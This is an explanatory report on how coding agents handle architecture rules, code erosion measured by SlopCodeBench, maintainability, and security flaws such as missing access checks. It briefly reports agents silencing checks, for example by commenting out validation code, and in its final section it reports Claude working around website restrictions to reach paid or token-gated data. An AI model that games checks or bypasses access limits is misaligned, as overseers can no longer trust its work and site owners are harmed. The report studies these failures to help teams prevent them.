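New violations were rare. After the rules were in place, 7,480 commits (saved changes) touched code covered by a rule, and 14 of them added a confirmed violation. The rate was 0.29% for commits with signs of agent involvement and 0.16% for other commits, but with so few violations the difference could easily be chance. The low rates are encouraging, although most of these commits probably gave nobody a reason to break the rule.

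### Turning a rule into a check

A common rule in web projects is that the client must not import server code. The client runs in the customer's browser, while the server handles things that customers shouldn't see, such as database passwords. In a context file, the rule takes one sentence, and Ghimire and Damian give this example:

> Never import from `src/server/` in `src/client/`.

A linter, which is a program that checks source code without running it, can enforce the same rule. Here is a version for ESLint, a linter for JavaScript:

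```js
export default [
  {
    files: ["src/client/**/*.js"],
    rules: {
      "no-restricted-imports": ["error", {
        patterns: [{
          group: ["**/server/**"],
          message: "Client code must not import server code. Request the data through the API."
        }]
      }]
    }
  }
];
```

The `files` line selects the client's code, and the `group` line bans any import whose path includes a folder called `server`. The team then sets up continuous integration, a service that runs checks on every pull request, to run ESLint and block the merge if ESLint reports an error.

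Suppose an agent is building the checkout page and needs the delivery price. The server already has a function that calculates it, so the agent imports that function. The page shows the right price and the tests pass, but ESLint reports an error with the message above. The agent replaces the import with a request to the server, runs ESLint again and gets no errors. The ESLint check makes the architectural rule a measurable goal, so the agent can work towards it as it would towards a passing test.

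Some evidence suggests that executable checks work better than prose. Canedo cites CodeSpec, a system that turns an architecture specification into programs that check the code while the agent writes it. On complex tasks, its pass rate was 71.8%, compared with 43.8% for specifications written as text. This resembles the earlier finding that agents did much better when they got their examples as test files. Ghimire and Damian cite a company that ran architectural checks in continuous integration, where developers fixed the violations before each release. But in another industrial study, more than half of the violations detected by a tool were still there four months later.

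A check like this fails at once if the existing code already breaks the rule. The Go project with 107 forbidden imports couldn't merge anything until somebody had removed them all. The usual solution is to list the existing violations as exceptions, so that the check fails only on new ones, and shorten the list over time. The list also gives the agent an accurate record of the migration's progress.

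The team also has to protect the check, because an agent could silence the error by changing the ESLint settings or adding a comment that disables the rule for one line. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* describes an agent that dealt with a type error by commenting out the validation code that caused it. The team could prevent both workarounds by requiring a person to approve any change to the settings file and any comment that disables the rule.

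### What a check can't decide

Even a protected check covers only part of what the team meant. The ESLint rule checks ordinary import statements, so it misses code the program loads while running. An agent could also copy the delivery calculation into the client. That would pass the ESLint check, but the shop would have two copies, and the checkout would show the wrong price as soon as somebody updated only one.

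Canedo's experiment had the same problem. In 11 of the 90 trials, the automatic checker found no violations but the judge gave 5 or less out of 10 for following the rules. In some of these, the program passed one service to another at startup, so the second could call the first directly without importing it. The checker also gave an average compliance score of 96.8% to the three programs that the agent built without any architectural guidance. None of them had an event bus, which made it easy to satisfy any prohibition that referred to one.

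Teams can also have a language model look for violations of this kind. Thoughtworks' *Architecture drift reduction with LLMs* (2026) reports that some of its teams combine a model with rule checkers such as ArchUnit. But a model is less reliable than a linter. When Canedo had GPT-5 rescore 30 programs that Sonnet 4.6 had already judged, the two models' scores for following the rules had a correlation of only 0.37. Sonnet also gave one program a perfect 10 even though the checker had found a forbidden import in it.

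Some architectural statements are therefore much easier to turn into measurable goals than others.

| Statement about the shop's architecture | Can a program check it? |
|---|---|
| Client code never imports server code | Yes, apart from copied code and unusual ways of loading it |
| Only the accounts module reads the accounts table | Mostly, by searching for database queries, though some programs assemble their queries as they run |
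| Services communicate only through the event bus | Partly, because a service can reach another without importing it |
| Each module has one clear responsibility | Only with a reviewer's judgement |
| Discounts should have their own module | No, because it depends on what the shop will want to change |

Many architecture rules can't be checked automatically as written. Ghimire and Damian found 357 sentences stating a dependency rule, which should be the easiest kind to automate, but could check only 176 of them. Some of the others named parts of the system that didn't correspond to any folder. A team can make such a rule checkable by rewriting it in terms of folders, and may also discover that its members disagree about which code belongs to that part.

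The last row of the table is a different kind of problem, because no rule exists until somebody chooses the boundary. Programs can measure some things about boundaries, such as how many imports cross between modules. But a low number doesn't mean the design is good, since a program with all its code in a single module has no such imports.

*From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026) draws on the computer scientist David Parnas, who argued in 1972 that a module should hide a design decision from the rest of the program. If the decision changes, developers need to change only that module. Choosing modules this way requires guessing which decisions are likely to change.

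For the shop's discount codes, the agent could put the calculation in the orders module or in a separate discount module. Both charge the right amount and pass the ESLint check. A separate module will probably save work if the owner plans to sell through an online marketplace that has its own discount rules, but it's just more code to maintain if the shop will only ever offer 10% off in December. An agent can explain this trade-off and suggest an answer, but it needs the owner to say which future is more likely. If the owner chooses the separate module, a linter can stop other code from bypassing it.

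## What happens to the code when an agent keeps extending its own work?

Nobody can tell whether the discount codes belong in their own module until the owner has made a few more requests, and most coding benchmarks end before then. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote a program and then extended it up to seven times, always starting from their own earlier code.

### A search tool in five stages

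SlopCodeBench has 36 problems divided into 196 stages. At each stage, the agent gets a new specification and the files it left from the previous stage. It doesn't get the earlier conversation, so it has to learn its own design again from the code. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, such as the commands it accepts and the output it prints. The agent never sees the tests.

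One of the problems asks for a tool that searches source code.

| Stage | What the agent has to add |
|---|---|
| 1 | Search Python files for exact text or for a regular expression, which is a pattern of characters |
| 2 | Search JavaScript and C++ files as well |
| 3 | Match the structure of code, for example every call to a function, whatever its arguments |
| 4 | Select pieces of code by more detailed rules, and fix matches automatically |
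| 5 | Search Go, Rust and Java files as well |

The quickest solution to stage 1 is a loop that opens every file ending in `.py` and tries each rule on the text. If the agent has assumed Python throughout the program, at stage 2 it has to find every place where it did so and add two more cases to each. Stage 3 is harder because the tool now needs a parser for each language to turn the text into a tree of its parts. An agent that keeps each language's details together can add Go at stage 5 by supplying the file endings and a parser. Otherwise, it has to add three more branches wherever the program treats languages differently. In one solution, the function that finds matches had reached 117 lines by stage 5, with a single loop handling every kind of rule.

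The shortcut at stage 1 was defensible. Nobody had told the agent that more languages were coming, and a simple loop is fine for a tool that will only ever search Python. The more important choice comes when a new request doesn't fit the design, and the agent can either reorganise the code or add another branch.

### How to measure structural erosion

Orlanski and colleagues wanted to measure how far agents let complexity pile up in this way. They started from cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. A function with no decisions has a complexity of 1, and each decision, such as an `if` or a loop, adds 1. This function has a complexity of 3:

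```python
def delivery_price(order):
    if order.total >= 50:
        return 0
    if order.country != "UK":
        return 12
    return 5
```

They then gave each function a mass, which also takes its length into account:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Structural erosion is the share of a program's mass in functions with a complexity above 10. It differs from Perry and Wolf's architectural erosion, which means breaking the rules of an intended design. A script can calculate structural erosion from the code alone, even if nobody wrote down a design.

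Suppose part of the online shop's program has three functions.

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check out an order | 20 | 100 | 20 × 10 = 200 |
| Look up a customer | 5 | 25 | 5 × 5 = 25 |
| Print a receipt | 5 | 16 | 5 × 4 = 20 |

Only the checkout function has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 200/245, or 0.82. The owner then asks for gift wrapping, which involves four decisions. If the agent adds 21 lines to the checkout function, the function's complexity rises to 24 and its mass to 24 × 11 = 264. Erosion rises to 264/309, or 0.85. If the agent instead writes a new 25-line function with a complexity of 5 and calls it from the checkout function, erosion falls to about 200/270, or 0.74. In both cases, the customer gets the same gift wrapping and the same tests pass.

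The benchmark's other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns, such as creating a variable and using it only once.

### What the agents did to their own code

None of the 15 models fully solved any of the problems. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 29 of the 196 stages (14.8%). This standard is strict because the tests from earlier stages still apply, so one early fault can spoil every later stage. GPT-5.5 passed all of a stage's new tests 28.1% of the time and all the tests of the stage's main features 66.8% of the time, so its programs mostly did the main job but had faults elsewhere.

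Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 went from 3.6 to 23.7. The number of complex functions will naturally grow as a program does more, but erosion is a share of the total, so it doesn't have to rise.

Claude Opus 4.7's solution to a problem called `forge` shows how this happens. Its main function started with 38 lines and a complexity of 13, and had grown to 240 lines and a complexity of 92 by the eighth and last stage. At first it used a standard Python library to read the command-line options. The agent later replaced the library with a hand-written loop for seven options, each with two nearly identical branches, although one short helper function could have handled them all.

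Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python projects, from hobby programs to major frameworks.

| | Average erosion | Average verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| Human projects, latest version | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Agents' programs, all stages | 0.68 | 0.44 |

By these measures, the agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in the human projects. Erosion also rose over time in 53% of the human projects, but much more slowly. The rates are only roughly comparable, because every agent stage adds a feature, while the researchers sampled the human projects at random commits.

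The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the agents, because their prompt told them to satisfy the specification and added, "That is all you need to do." Many of the people behind the 473 projects expected to maintain their code for years. The result is best read as what agents produce when asked only for the required behaviour.

Newer models haven't clearly improved on this. The benchmark's leaderboard, on Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* page, shows GPT-6 Astra passing 16.33% of stages, only three stages more than GPT-5.5. Astra's erosion was 0.56 at a very high effort setting and 0.70 at a medium one, compared with 0.49 for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 14.29% of stages, with erosion of 0.70.

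### Asking for better code

The obvious response is to ask for better code, and Orlanski and colleagues tried two prompts that did so. One listed habits to avoid, such as wordiness and over-engineering, with these results:

| Model | Erosion, plain prompt | Erosion, list of habits to avoid | Stages correct, plain prompt | Stages correct, list of habits to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
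| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

The other prompt, which made the agent write a plan before coding, reduced erosion less. Both prompts made the code better at the start but had little effect on how fast it declined afterwards. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved from start to finish when it was given the list of habits. The two prompts also raised the cost per stage by 12% on average, and with the list, the number of stages GPT-5.5 got right fell from 29 to 18.

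*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) had far more success by giving agents measurements while they worked. Each time an agent changed code, a tool listed the changed functions with a complexity above 6 and prompted the agent to bring them under that limit. A control group got the same general advice about clean code after each change, but no measurements.

On SlopCodeBench, GPT-6 Luna finished with an average erosion of 0.70 when it got only the advice, and close to zero with the complexity reports. The reports kept average erosion at or below 0.022 at every stage for all four models in the study, so agents can extend their own code without this kind of decline. Chapados and colleagues found no detectable change in any model's score on the hidden tests, but they couldn't rule out a small loss on SlopCodeBench, where agents that also got reports on untested lines scored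 an estimated 1.7 points lower.

An agent can meet a complexity limit by splitting a long function into pieces without simplifying anything. To see how much of the gain came from splitting, the researchers merged every function used only once back into the code that called it, for both groups. For three of the four models, only 8% to 18% of the difference in erosion on SlopCodeBench remained, so most of the gain seems to have come from splitting functions.

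Splitting code can still be useful. In a manual review of 20 of the largest reductions, 17 had split the code into named parts that a developer could test separately. The same three models' SlopCodeBench programs also had 14% to 21% fewer branches in total.

Like the ESLint rule for the shop's imports, the complexity report turns part of good design into a measurable goal, but it leaves the rest of the design unchecked. For example, a search tool could have only short, simple functions and still need changes in 30 of them to support Go.

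### Code that nobody needed

Agents can also make a program more complicated than the job requires. If the shop only wants to take 10% off in December, an agent could get the price right by writing a general system for defining new types of discount, copying the calculation into three different pages, or setting up a separate server to run it.

Different models seem to overcomplicate code in different ways. In a blog post about an earlier version of SlopCodeBench, Orlanski reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tended to copy and paste code, while GPT-5.3 Codex added too many layers of abstraction. Both produced oversized functions.

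In small fixes, wordy code is more common than over-engineering. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) used two language models to judge why some of the agents' working fixes were longer than the human ones. The models attributed the extra length to wordy code in about 60% of these fixes and to changes beyond the request in 50% to 65%. Overly defensive code, such as checks for things that can't happen, was a cause in 20% to 30%, and general over-engineering in only about 10%. METR's maintainers had also complained about wordy fixes.

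Agents have more room for needless abstraction when they design something for others to build on. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026), agents designed libraries that other agents then used to write programs. The programs passed 84.1% to 86.6% of their tests whichever library they used, and 86.4% with no library. The overall scores, which mainly reflected how simple the programs were, varied much more. Established libraries scored 12.3 points higher than no library, but one by DeepSeek V4 Pro scored lower than no library. On Haskell tasks, about 70% of the agent-written libraries did worse than no library. The tests didn't detect that these libraries failed to save their users work.

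*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on generated code, cites an analysis by the company GitClear that found the share of copied lines was rising and the share of lines moved during reorganisation was falling. That fits what happened in SlopCodeBench, although a general trend can't show that agents caused these changes.

Oversized solutions can be expensive. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* describes a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a development dataset. Without checking how much data there was, the agent chose a database costing $375 a month and duplicated other services. Everything appeared to work. Six months later, the developer got a $2,400 bill for a setup that should have cost about $30.

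The study rates that bill as critical in severity and unjustified reorganisation of code as low. But its cases come from public bug reports, and people are much more likely to report a shocking bill than a program that has gradually become tedious to change. The study therefore provides little evidence of how much harm over-complicated code does in the long run.

Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby (2026) conclude in *AI-Generated Smells* that more capable models write more bloated code, with parts that depend too closely on one another. In their first experiment, five models each attempted 90 programming-contest problems. The largest, Qwen Coder 480B, wrote 11 overlong functions, its 30B version wrote 7, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 5. Two weaker models wrote 2 and 0, and the human solutions contained 1. Zhu and colleagues explain that the weaker models often failed before writing enough code to produce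 an overlong function.

A more detailed prompt didn't help, and Qwen Coder 480B's count rose from 11 to 13. But that prompt told the models to put their core logic in a single function, which may well have caused some of the overlong functions.

In the second experiment, MetaGPT, a system whose agents play different roles in a software company, wrote 20 programs. Zhu and colleagues counted architectural smells, which are patterns in a program's structure that often signal a design problem. The count rose with the number of lines, with a rank correlation of 0.94. A longer program has more places for a smell to occur, so the count would rise even if the quality of the code stayed the same. The correlation therefore doesn't establish the law that Zhu and colleagues draw from it, that quality collapses as agents write more code. All 20 programs came from a single model, so this experiment can't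 show that more capable models create more dependencies.

The prompts demanded modular code, and the agents split their code into separate files but scattered related behaviour across them. Zhu and colleagues call this a "modular mirage".

The link between capability and bloat may not hold for newer models either. In a comparison by the Ruby on Rails project (2026), Claude Opus 5 wrote the wordiest changes, at 1.65 times the median for each task. Such habits varied between models but didn't predict which tasks a model would solve.

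### Why established projects may hold up better

Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, examined whether architecture suffers when teams adopt coding agents. They studied 151 open-source Java projects. Context files or credits in the commit history showed that 74 had adopted agents, and the other 77 were similar projects with no sign of adoption. They followed each project for 13 months and compared how the two groups changed.

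The study counted four architectural smells, including packages that depend on each other in a circle and packages with too many responsibilities. After adoption, projects had 12.8% more code than expected but only 1.1% more smells, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7%.

That fall doesn't mean the architecture improved. Suppose a project has 120 smells in 40,000 lines, or 3.0 per thousand. If an agent adds 5,000 lines without creating any smells, the rate drops to 2.7, but the 120 old ones are still there. Larsen and Moghaddam themselves warn other researchers about this.

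*Beyond Passing Tests* contrasts its result with a study by He and colleagues of 806 projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. In those projects, warnings from code-checking tools rose by 30% and complexity by 41%, while the amount of code rose by 28.6%. Warnings grew roughly in line with the code, but complexity relative to the amount of code rose by about 10% (1.41/1.286). According to *Beyond Passing Tests*, the added warnings and complexity persisted, while the gain in development speed was temporary.

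Both results can be true because code can become more complex inside a function without adding circular dependencies between modules. The main function in `forge`, for example, reached a complexity of 92 without creating a circular dependency. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that agents may write more complicated code within modules while respecting the boundaries between them, though they haven't tested this.

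The Java projects were also more than six years old on average, so people had settled most of the structure before agents started working on them, and maintainers were presumably still reviewing changes. In SlopCodeBench and the MetaGPT experiment, agents started with an empty folder. Agents may be much better at following a structure they can see in the code than at inventing one.

The Java data are consistent with anything from an 8% fall in architectural smells to an 11% rise, and at the upper end smells would be growing almost as fast as the code. Six months may also be too short for damage to show. Architectural smells don't cover every design rule, either. If an agent writes invoice code that reads the shop's accounts table directly, it breaks the rule about the accounts module without necessarily creating any of the four smells.

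### Does structure matter if agents can rewrite the code?

Good structure takes effort now and makes later changes easier. That effort may not be worthwhile if an agent can make each change for a few dollars, or replace the whole program when it gets too messy. The developer who writes about long-lived software already takes this view of one-off programs, and some evidence supports extending it to other programs.

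*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) tested Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, on six pairs of code repositories. The two versions in each pair behaved the same and had the same architecture, but one was much messier, with longer functions, duplicated logic or unused code. The agent attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version. Its pass rate was the same on both, but on the clean versions it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

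Trivedi and Schmitt found no effect on success, even though they work for SonarSource, which sells tools for finding messy code. The token savings are also small in dollars. GPT-6 Astra cost $3.87 per stage on SlopCodeBench at its highest listed setting, so an 8% saving would be about 31 cents.

SlopCodeBench's own data support the same conclusion. A program's erosion at one stage had almost no correlation (−0.02) with how well the agent did at the next, and only a weak one (0.17) with the next stage's cost. The program's length correlated more strongly with that cost (0.50). So far there is little evidence that concentrated complexity stops agents from making the next change, at least in benchmark-sized programs. Chapados and colleagues expect it to matter more in codebases of millions of lines, but nobody has tested this yet.

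Even so, agents' code does seem to make later work harder. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) took real issues from open-source projects and removed the bodies of the functions that the fix would have to change. An agent rewrote those functions until they passed the existing tests. An agent then tried to fix the issue, starting from either the agent's rewrite or the original human code.

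Agents did worse on the agent-written version in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Changes to how the code checked its inputs or handled errors helped explain the difference, but the complexity and length of the rewritten functions didn't. For example, the agent's version might return an empty value where the human version reported an error, and the existing tests accepted both. A language model classified such a change as still present and directly related to the failing test in about a fifth of the cases examined, so most of the failures have other causes, which Patel and colleagues couldn't identify.

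Treating code as disposable is risky because each rewrite can change behaviour that no test covers but that other code, or a customer, relies on. The risk is lower if the team has a reliable way to check that the new code behaves correctly, but 19 regressions still got through in Bun's port, which had a thorough test suite and a working original to compare against.

A team without good tests would first have to work out what the old program does and why. When Sas and colleagues had language models reconstruct design documents from code, the documents were clear and consistent but less factually reliable. The models also had trouble recovering quality attributes (requirements such as speed and reliability), especially in larger repositories. Even with a complete description, the rewrite wouldn't be easy. In an earlier experiment, agents did worse when given a whole specification at once than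 when given the same requirements in stages.

Trivedi and Schmitt's pairs also shared an architecture, so their result doesn't show that agents can cope with a bad one. A small experiment in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) suggests that it matters where code is placed. When the researchers put irrelevant code inside files that the agents had to read, Claude succeeded in one of six attempts and Codex in two. When they put it in separate documents, Claude succeeded in two of three and Codex in all three. There were too few attempts to be conclusive, but it makes sense that an agent copes better with irrelevant code when it doesn't have to open it. Good boundaries between modules also keep an agent from having to open code it doesn't need.

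Some parts of a program are much easier to replace than others. The shop's sales report only reads data, so an agent could rewrite it every month, and the worst result would probably be a wrong figure that somebody notices. Rewriting the customer accounts replaces the code but keeps the customers' records. If the first version identified people by email address, every order in the database may refer to one, and the next version has to handle those references however clean its code is. The owner can be careless about the code inside the report, but should think hard about how the shop stores its orders and accounts, and how the report reads them.

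## Which security requirements can a working program still miss?

The shop's owner also has to decide who may read the stored orders and accounts, and ordinary tests are bad at checking that the program enforces this decision. A functional test checks that a chosen input produces the right output, but a security requirement is usually that no input may produce a certain result, such as showing one customer's invoice to another customer.

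### An invoice page that passes its tests

Suppose an agent adds a page that shows an invoice when a customer opens its address. Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026), in *ABSENTIA*, discuss an example much like this one:

```python
@app.get("/invoices/<int:number>")
@login_required
def show_invoice(number):
    invoice = Invoice.query.filter_by(number=number).first_or_404()
    return render_template("invoice.html", invoice=invoice)
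```

The second line rejects anyone who hasn't logged in. The agent's test logs in as a customer called Ana, opens her invoice, number 1001, and checks the total. The test passes, but the function doesn't check whose invoice it is, so any customer can read every invoice.

If the shop has 1,000 customers with ten invoices each, there are 10 million ways to pair a customer with an invoice. The page should work for 10,000 of those pairs and refuse the other 9,990,000. The agent tested one pair that should work. The missing test uses one that shouldn't:

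```python
def test_customers_cannot_open_each_others_invoices():
    log_in_as("ben")
    response = client.get("/invoices/1001")  # this invoice is Ana's
    assert response.status_code == 404
```

Code 404 means "page not found", so Ben doesn't learn that the invoice exists. The test covers only one pair of customers, but it's good evidence about the rest because the page treats all customers alike. The agent can make the test pass by looking up the invoice by customer as well as number, with `filter_by(number=number, customer_id=current_user.id)`.

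That fixes one page. The shop may later want invoices as PDFs, in emails and in search results, and an agent could leave the check out of any of them. An architectural decision can prevent most of these mistakes. The team could let only the invoices module read the invoices table, and make that module's ordinary search function always require a customer. Code for a new page then couldn't fetch an invoice without specifying the customer it should belong to. The accountant's pages would need a separate function with an obvious name, such as `all_customers_invoices`, which a reviewer would notice on a customer's page.

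Duarte and colleagues describe a flaw like this in OpenReview, a platform that runs peer review for conferences. In November 2025, the flaw exposed the identities of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 submissions, and people who got the data harassed reviewers and offered them bribes.

### How often working code is insecure

To measure how often agents leave such flaws, researchers run functional tests and security tests on the same code. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark built from 186 features of open-source Python projects. A person had originally written each feature with a security flaw, which the project later fixed. The researchers removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again from a description of what it should do. Claude 4 Sonnet, running in the SWE-agent harness, wrote working code for 57.0% of the tasks,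 but only 11.8% of its solutions both worked and were secure.

In one task, agents had to write the function that checks passwords in Django. The project's version runs a fake check when an account has no usable password, so that every call takes about the same time. One agent's version returned immediately in that case. Its results were all correct, but the difference in timing could reveal which usernames exist, and a test that only compares outputs wouldn't detect it.

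Newer models do better. The security company Endor Labs keeps a public leaderboard based on SusVibes. In March 2026, 62.6% of the solutions by OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 worked, and 17.3% both worked and were secure. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 82.1% and 34.1%, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 87.2% and 37.4%. Of the 156 solutions by Fable 5.1 that passed the functional tests, 67 were secure.

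Haynes says that merging agents' code because it passes functional tests is like flipping a coin. That's fair for code like the benchmark's, but every task in the benchmark has a known security flaw in its history. Many everyday changes, such as rewording an email, give an agent little opportunity to create one. The benchmark also can't show that agents are worse than people, since people got all of these tasks wrong the first time.

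In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of code by turning 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages into 450 tasks. For each vulnerability, agents had to write the affected functions, the whole files that contained them, or a larger part of the program. The security tests then attacked the running program and checked whether the attack worked. The six models wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest share of solutions that both worked and were secure, at 25.1%.

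Agents were at least as secure when they had more code to write as when they had less. GPT-5.6 Sol produced secure, working code in nearly a third of the largest tasks, its best result. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to recreate the code that the rest of the program was designed around, including the flaw. If they are right, following visible structure, which may have protected the architecture of the older Java projects, can also preserve old security mistakes.

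Memory can distort the scores in both directions. Compagna (2026), also at Endor Labs, found that agents had inflated some scores by recalling the projects' published fixes. Wu and colleagues found that in some failed attempts, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had reproduced the original code from memory, including the vulnerability.

The results also depend on how researchers choose the tasks. In the 392 tasks of *BaxBench* (2025), models write the server side of 28 applications using various web frameworks. Attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs from the 11 models in the original study. The rate was much higher on SusVibes, whose tasks all come from features that had previously been implemented with security flaws.

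### Does it help to mention security?

Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, points out that an agent can fail a security test because it can't write the defence or because it doesn't infer that anyone wants it. Mentioning security should help only with the second problem. Three groups of researchers have tried this. The BaxBench figures come from Farinha's run of 28 tasks.

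| Benchmark and model | What the model was told about security | Working code | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes, Claude 4 Sonnet | A general reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| | To choose the likely weaknesses from a list before coding | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| | Which weakness to avoid | 55.4% | 15.1% |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol | Nothing | 89.1% | 24.7% |
| | One sentence asking for secure code | 87.6% | 46.2% |
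| Last Secure Code Benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Nothing | 73.6% | 18.0% |
| | One sentence asking for secure code | 70.4% | 19.1% |
| BaxBench, Claude Opus 4.5 | Nothing | 93% | 61% |
| | Requirements selected from a security manual | 75% | 64% |
| | Which weaknesses the tests look for | 96% | 82% |

One sentence nearly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's share of secure solutions with almost no loss of function. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max each gained about 16 points. The small gains on SusVibes don't contradict this, because Claude 4 Sonnet is an older model and had already received a general reminder in the baseline. DeepSeek-V4-Pro hardly benefited. Wu and colleagues found large gaps in its knowledge of basic defences, so it may have been unable to write them.

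The loss of function in Farinha's experiment was smaller than it looks. With the manual's requirements, the model failed six tasks that it had passed without them. Two of the failures were real mistakes. In the other four, the code was stricter than the functional tests allowed. One program required passwords of at least eight characters while the test used a five-character one, and another would not start because the benchmark's secret key was too short. These tests resemble the SWE-Bench Pro tests that enforced unstated class names, except that they required weaker security. The same could happen at a company whose old tests use weak passwords such as "admin".

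Farinha also wrote the manual and tried each task once per condition. The number of programs that were both secure and working rose only from 17 to 18. The experiment is more useful for explaining why functional scores drop than for showing that the manual works.

### Flaws that a program can look for

Wu and colleagues sorted the vulnerabilities by the kind of defence they need. Agents did best on memory safety, where 34.3% of attempts were both working and secure, compared with 18.3% for access control and 0.7% for flaws that expose information. A typical memory error is reading past the end of a list, which careful programmers prevent anyway by adding a check next to the code that reads it. Adding the reminder to write secure code took three of the four models to about 50% on memory safety. The reminder doesn't specify which data the program should withhold, and it hardly helped with exposed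 information.

Tools can find many memory errors automatically. A sanitizer adds checks to a program during compilation. If the running program accesses memory it shouldn't, the sanitizer stops it and reports the line. A fuzzer runs the program on huge numbers of generated inputs and varies the ones that reach new parts of the code to reach more of it. The sanitizer can detect memory errors on these inputs without anyone having to work out the correct outputs.

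A fuzzer and a sanitizer together make a good oracle for an agent. If the shop had a C program that resized product photos, the goal could be eight hours of fuzzing without a sanitizer report. Each failure gives the agent a file that triggers the error and the line where it happened, and the agent can rerun that file within seconds of changing the code. The oracle is still partial, because inputs the fuzzer never reached could still trigger errors. Some languages rule out most of these errors at compile time, as Rust does outside "unsafe" blocks like those in Bun.

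Tools can also often find injection flaws, which let text from a user become part of a command. If the shop's invoice search pastes the customer's words straight into a database query, certain words could change what the query does. It is safer to send the words separately, so that the database treats them only as text to look for. A static analysis tool (a linter is a simple kind) can trace the words from the search box to the query and report an error if they arrive in an unsafe form. Duarte and colleagues explain that this rule is the same in every program, so somebody can write it once for a language and its libraries. The team can then run it on every pull request, like the ESLint rule about imports.

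Agents often need a separate security check, even when they test their own work thoroughly. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, Kimi-K3 wrote code for importing files and tested it with 33 checks of its own. The code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests because it used a parser's default setting, which treats the contents of an uploaded file as safe. Two other models used the same library's safe setting. A tool could flag the default setting wherever it appears, without any information about the program.

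### Flaws that depend on who may see what

The invoice page uses no dangerous function and passes no suspicious text to a query. Duarte and colleagues note that the same code would be correct in an application where everyone shares the invoices. Whether the code has a flaw depends on who is allowed to see the invoices, which differs between applications.

General tools therefore miss most flaws of this type. Duarte and colleagues ran two widely used static analysis tools, CodeQL and Semgrep, on 30 published access-control flaws, and neither found any. An agent without a particular search method found three. The researchers then built ABSENTIA, a system that lists every request an application accepts. For each request, an agent works out what the code seems meant to guarantee and tries to describe a request that would break that guarantee. ABSENTIA found 19 of the 30 flaws using the same model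 as the earlier agent. A language model confirmed only 51% of ABSENTIA's reports, so someone still has to sort the real flaws from the false alarms.

Some code contains a security check that looks right but doesn't work. *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program in which users can delete access tokens, the credentials that let automated tools log in. Before deleting a token, the program checks whether the user is allowed to delete the owner's tokens. But it treats the current user as the owner instead of looking up the real one, so the check always passes, even when the token belongs to someone else. When the researchers asked a language model whether the program restricted deletion, the model cited this check as proof.

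Yang and colleagues' system, FLINT, uses a separate program to verify the model's answers. The model lists the places where an application reads or changes stored data and the checks it identifies as protecting them. The separate program then traces where the values in each check come from, and accepts the check only if it concerns the right user and the right record. In a test on 69 flaws, FLINT reported 85.2% of them, while the same model working alone reported 46.7%. FLINT also found 112 new flaws in popular open-source applications. With such a system, part of access control could become a measurable goal, since an agent could keep working until every access has a verified check.

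Neither system can recover a decision that nobody has made. If the shop has never decided whether support staff may see invoices, the code can't contain the answer. The owner can settle it by filling in a short table:

| Who is asking | May they see Ana's invoice? | May they cancel it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No |
| Ana's colleague on the same company account | Yes | No |
| Another customer | No | No |
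| Support staff | No | No |
| The accountant | Yes | Yes |

Each of the ten answers can become a test for the agent, like Ben's. The table also shows that the repaired invoice page is still wrong. The page searches only for Ana's own invoices and would deny her colleague access, because the agent had assumed that an account represents one person. A test suite that checks only for leaks would miss this error.

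Few teams seem to give agents this kind of information. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li et al., 2025) studied 2,303 context files from open-source projects and found that 75.9% explained how to run tests and 68.1% described the architecture, but only 14.8% mentioned security. Some teams may keep their security rules in other documents that the agent has to find for itself. Even so, adding both the table and a one-sentence reminder to a context file takes little effort.

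### What the agent itself may touch

The table could have another row for the coding agent. An agent writing the invoice page needs a database to test it on, and the quickest option is the shop's real one. The team could tell the agent to leave customers' data alone, but that only works if the agent obeys.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. Usually, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping, for example to reach data that required payment or a token. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact, but it has cut off live web access in its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

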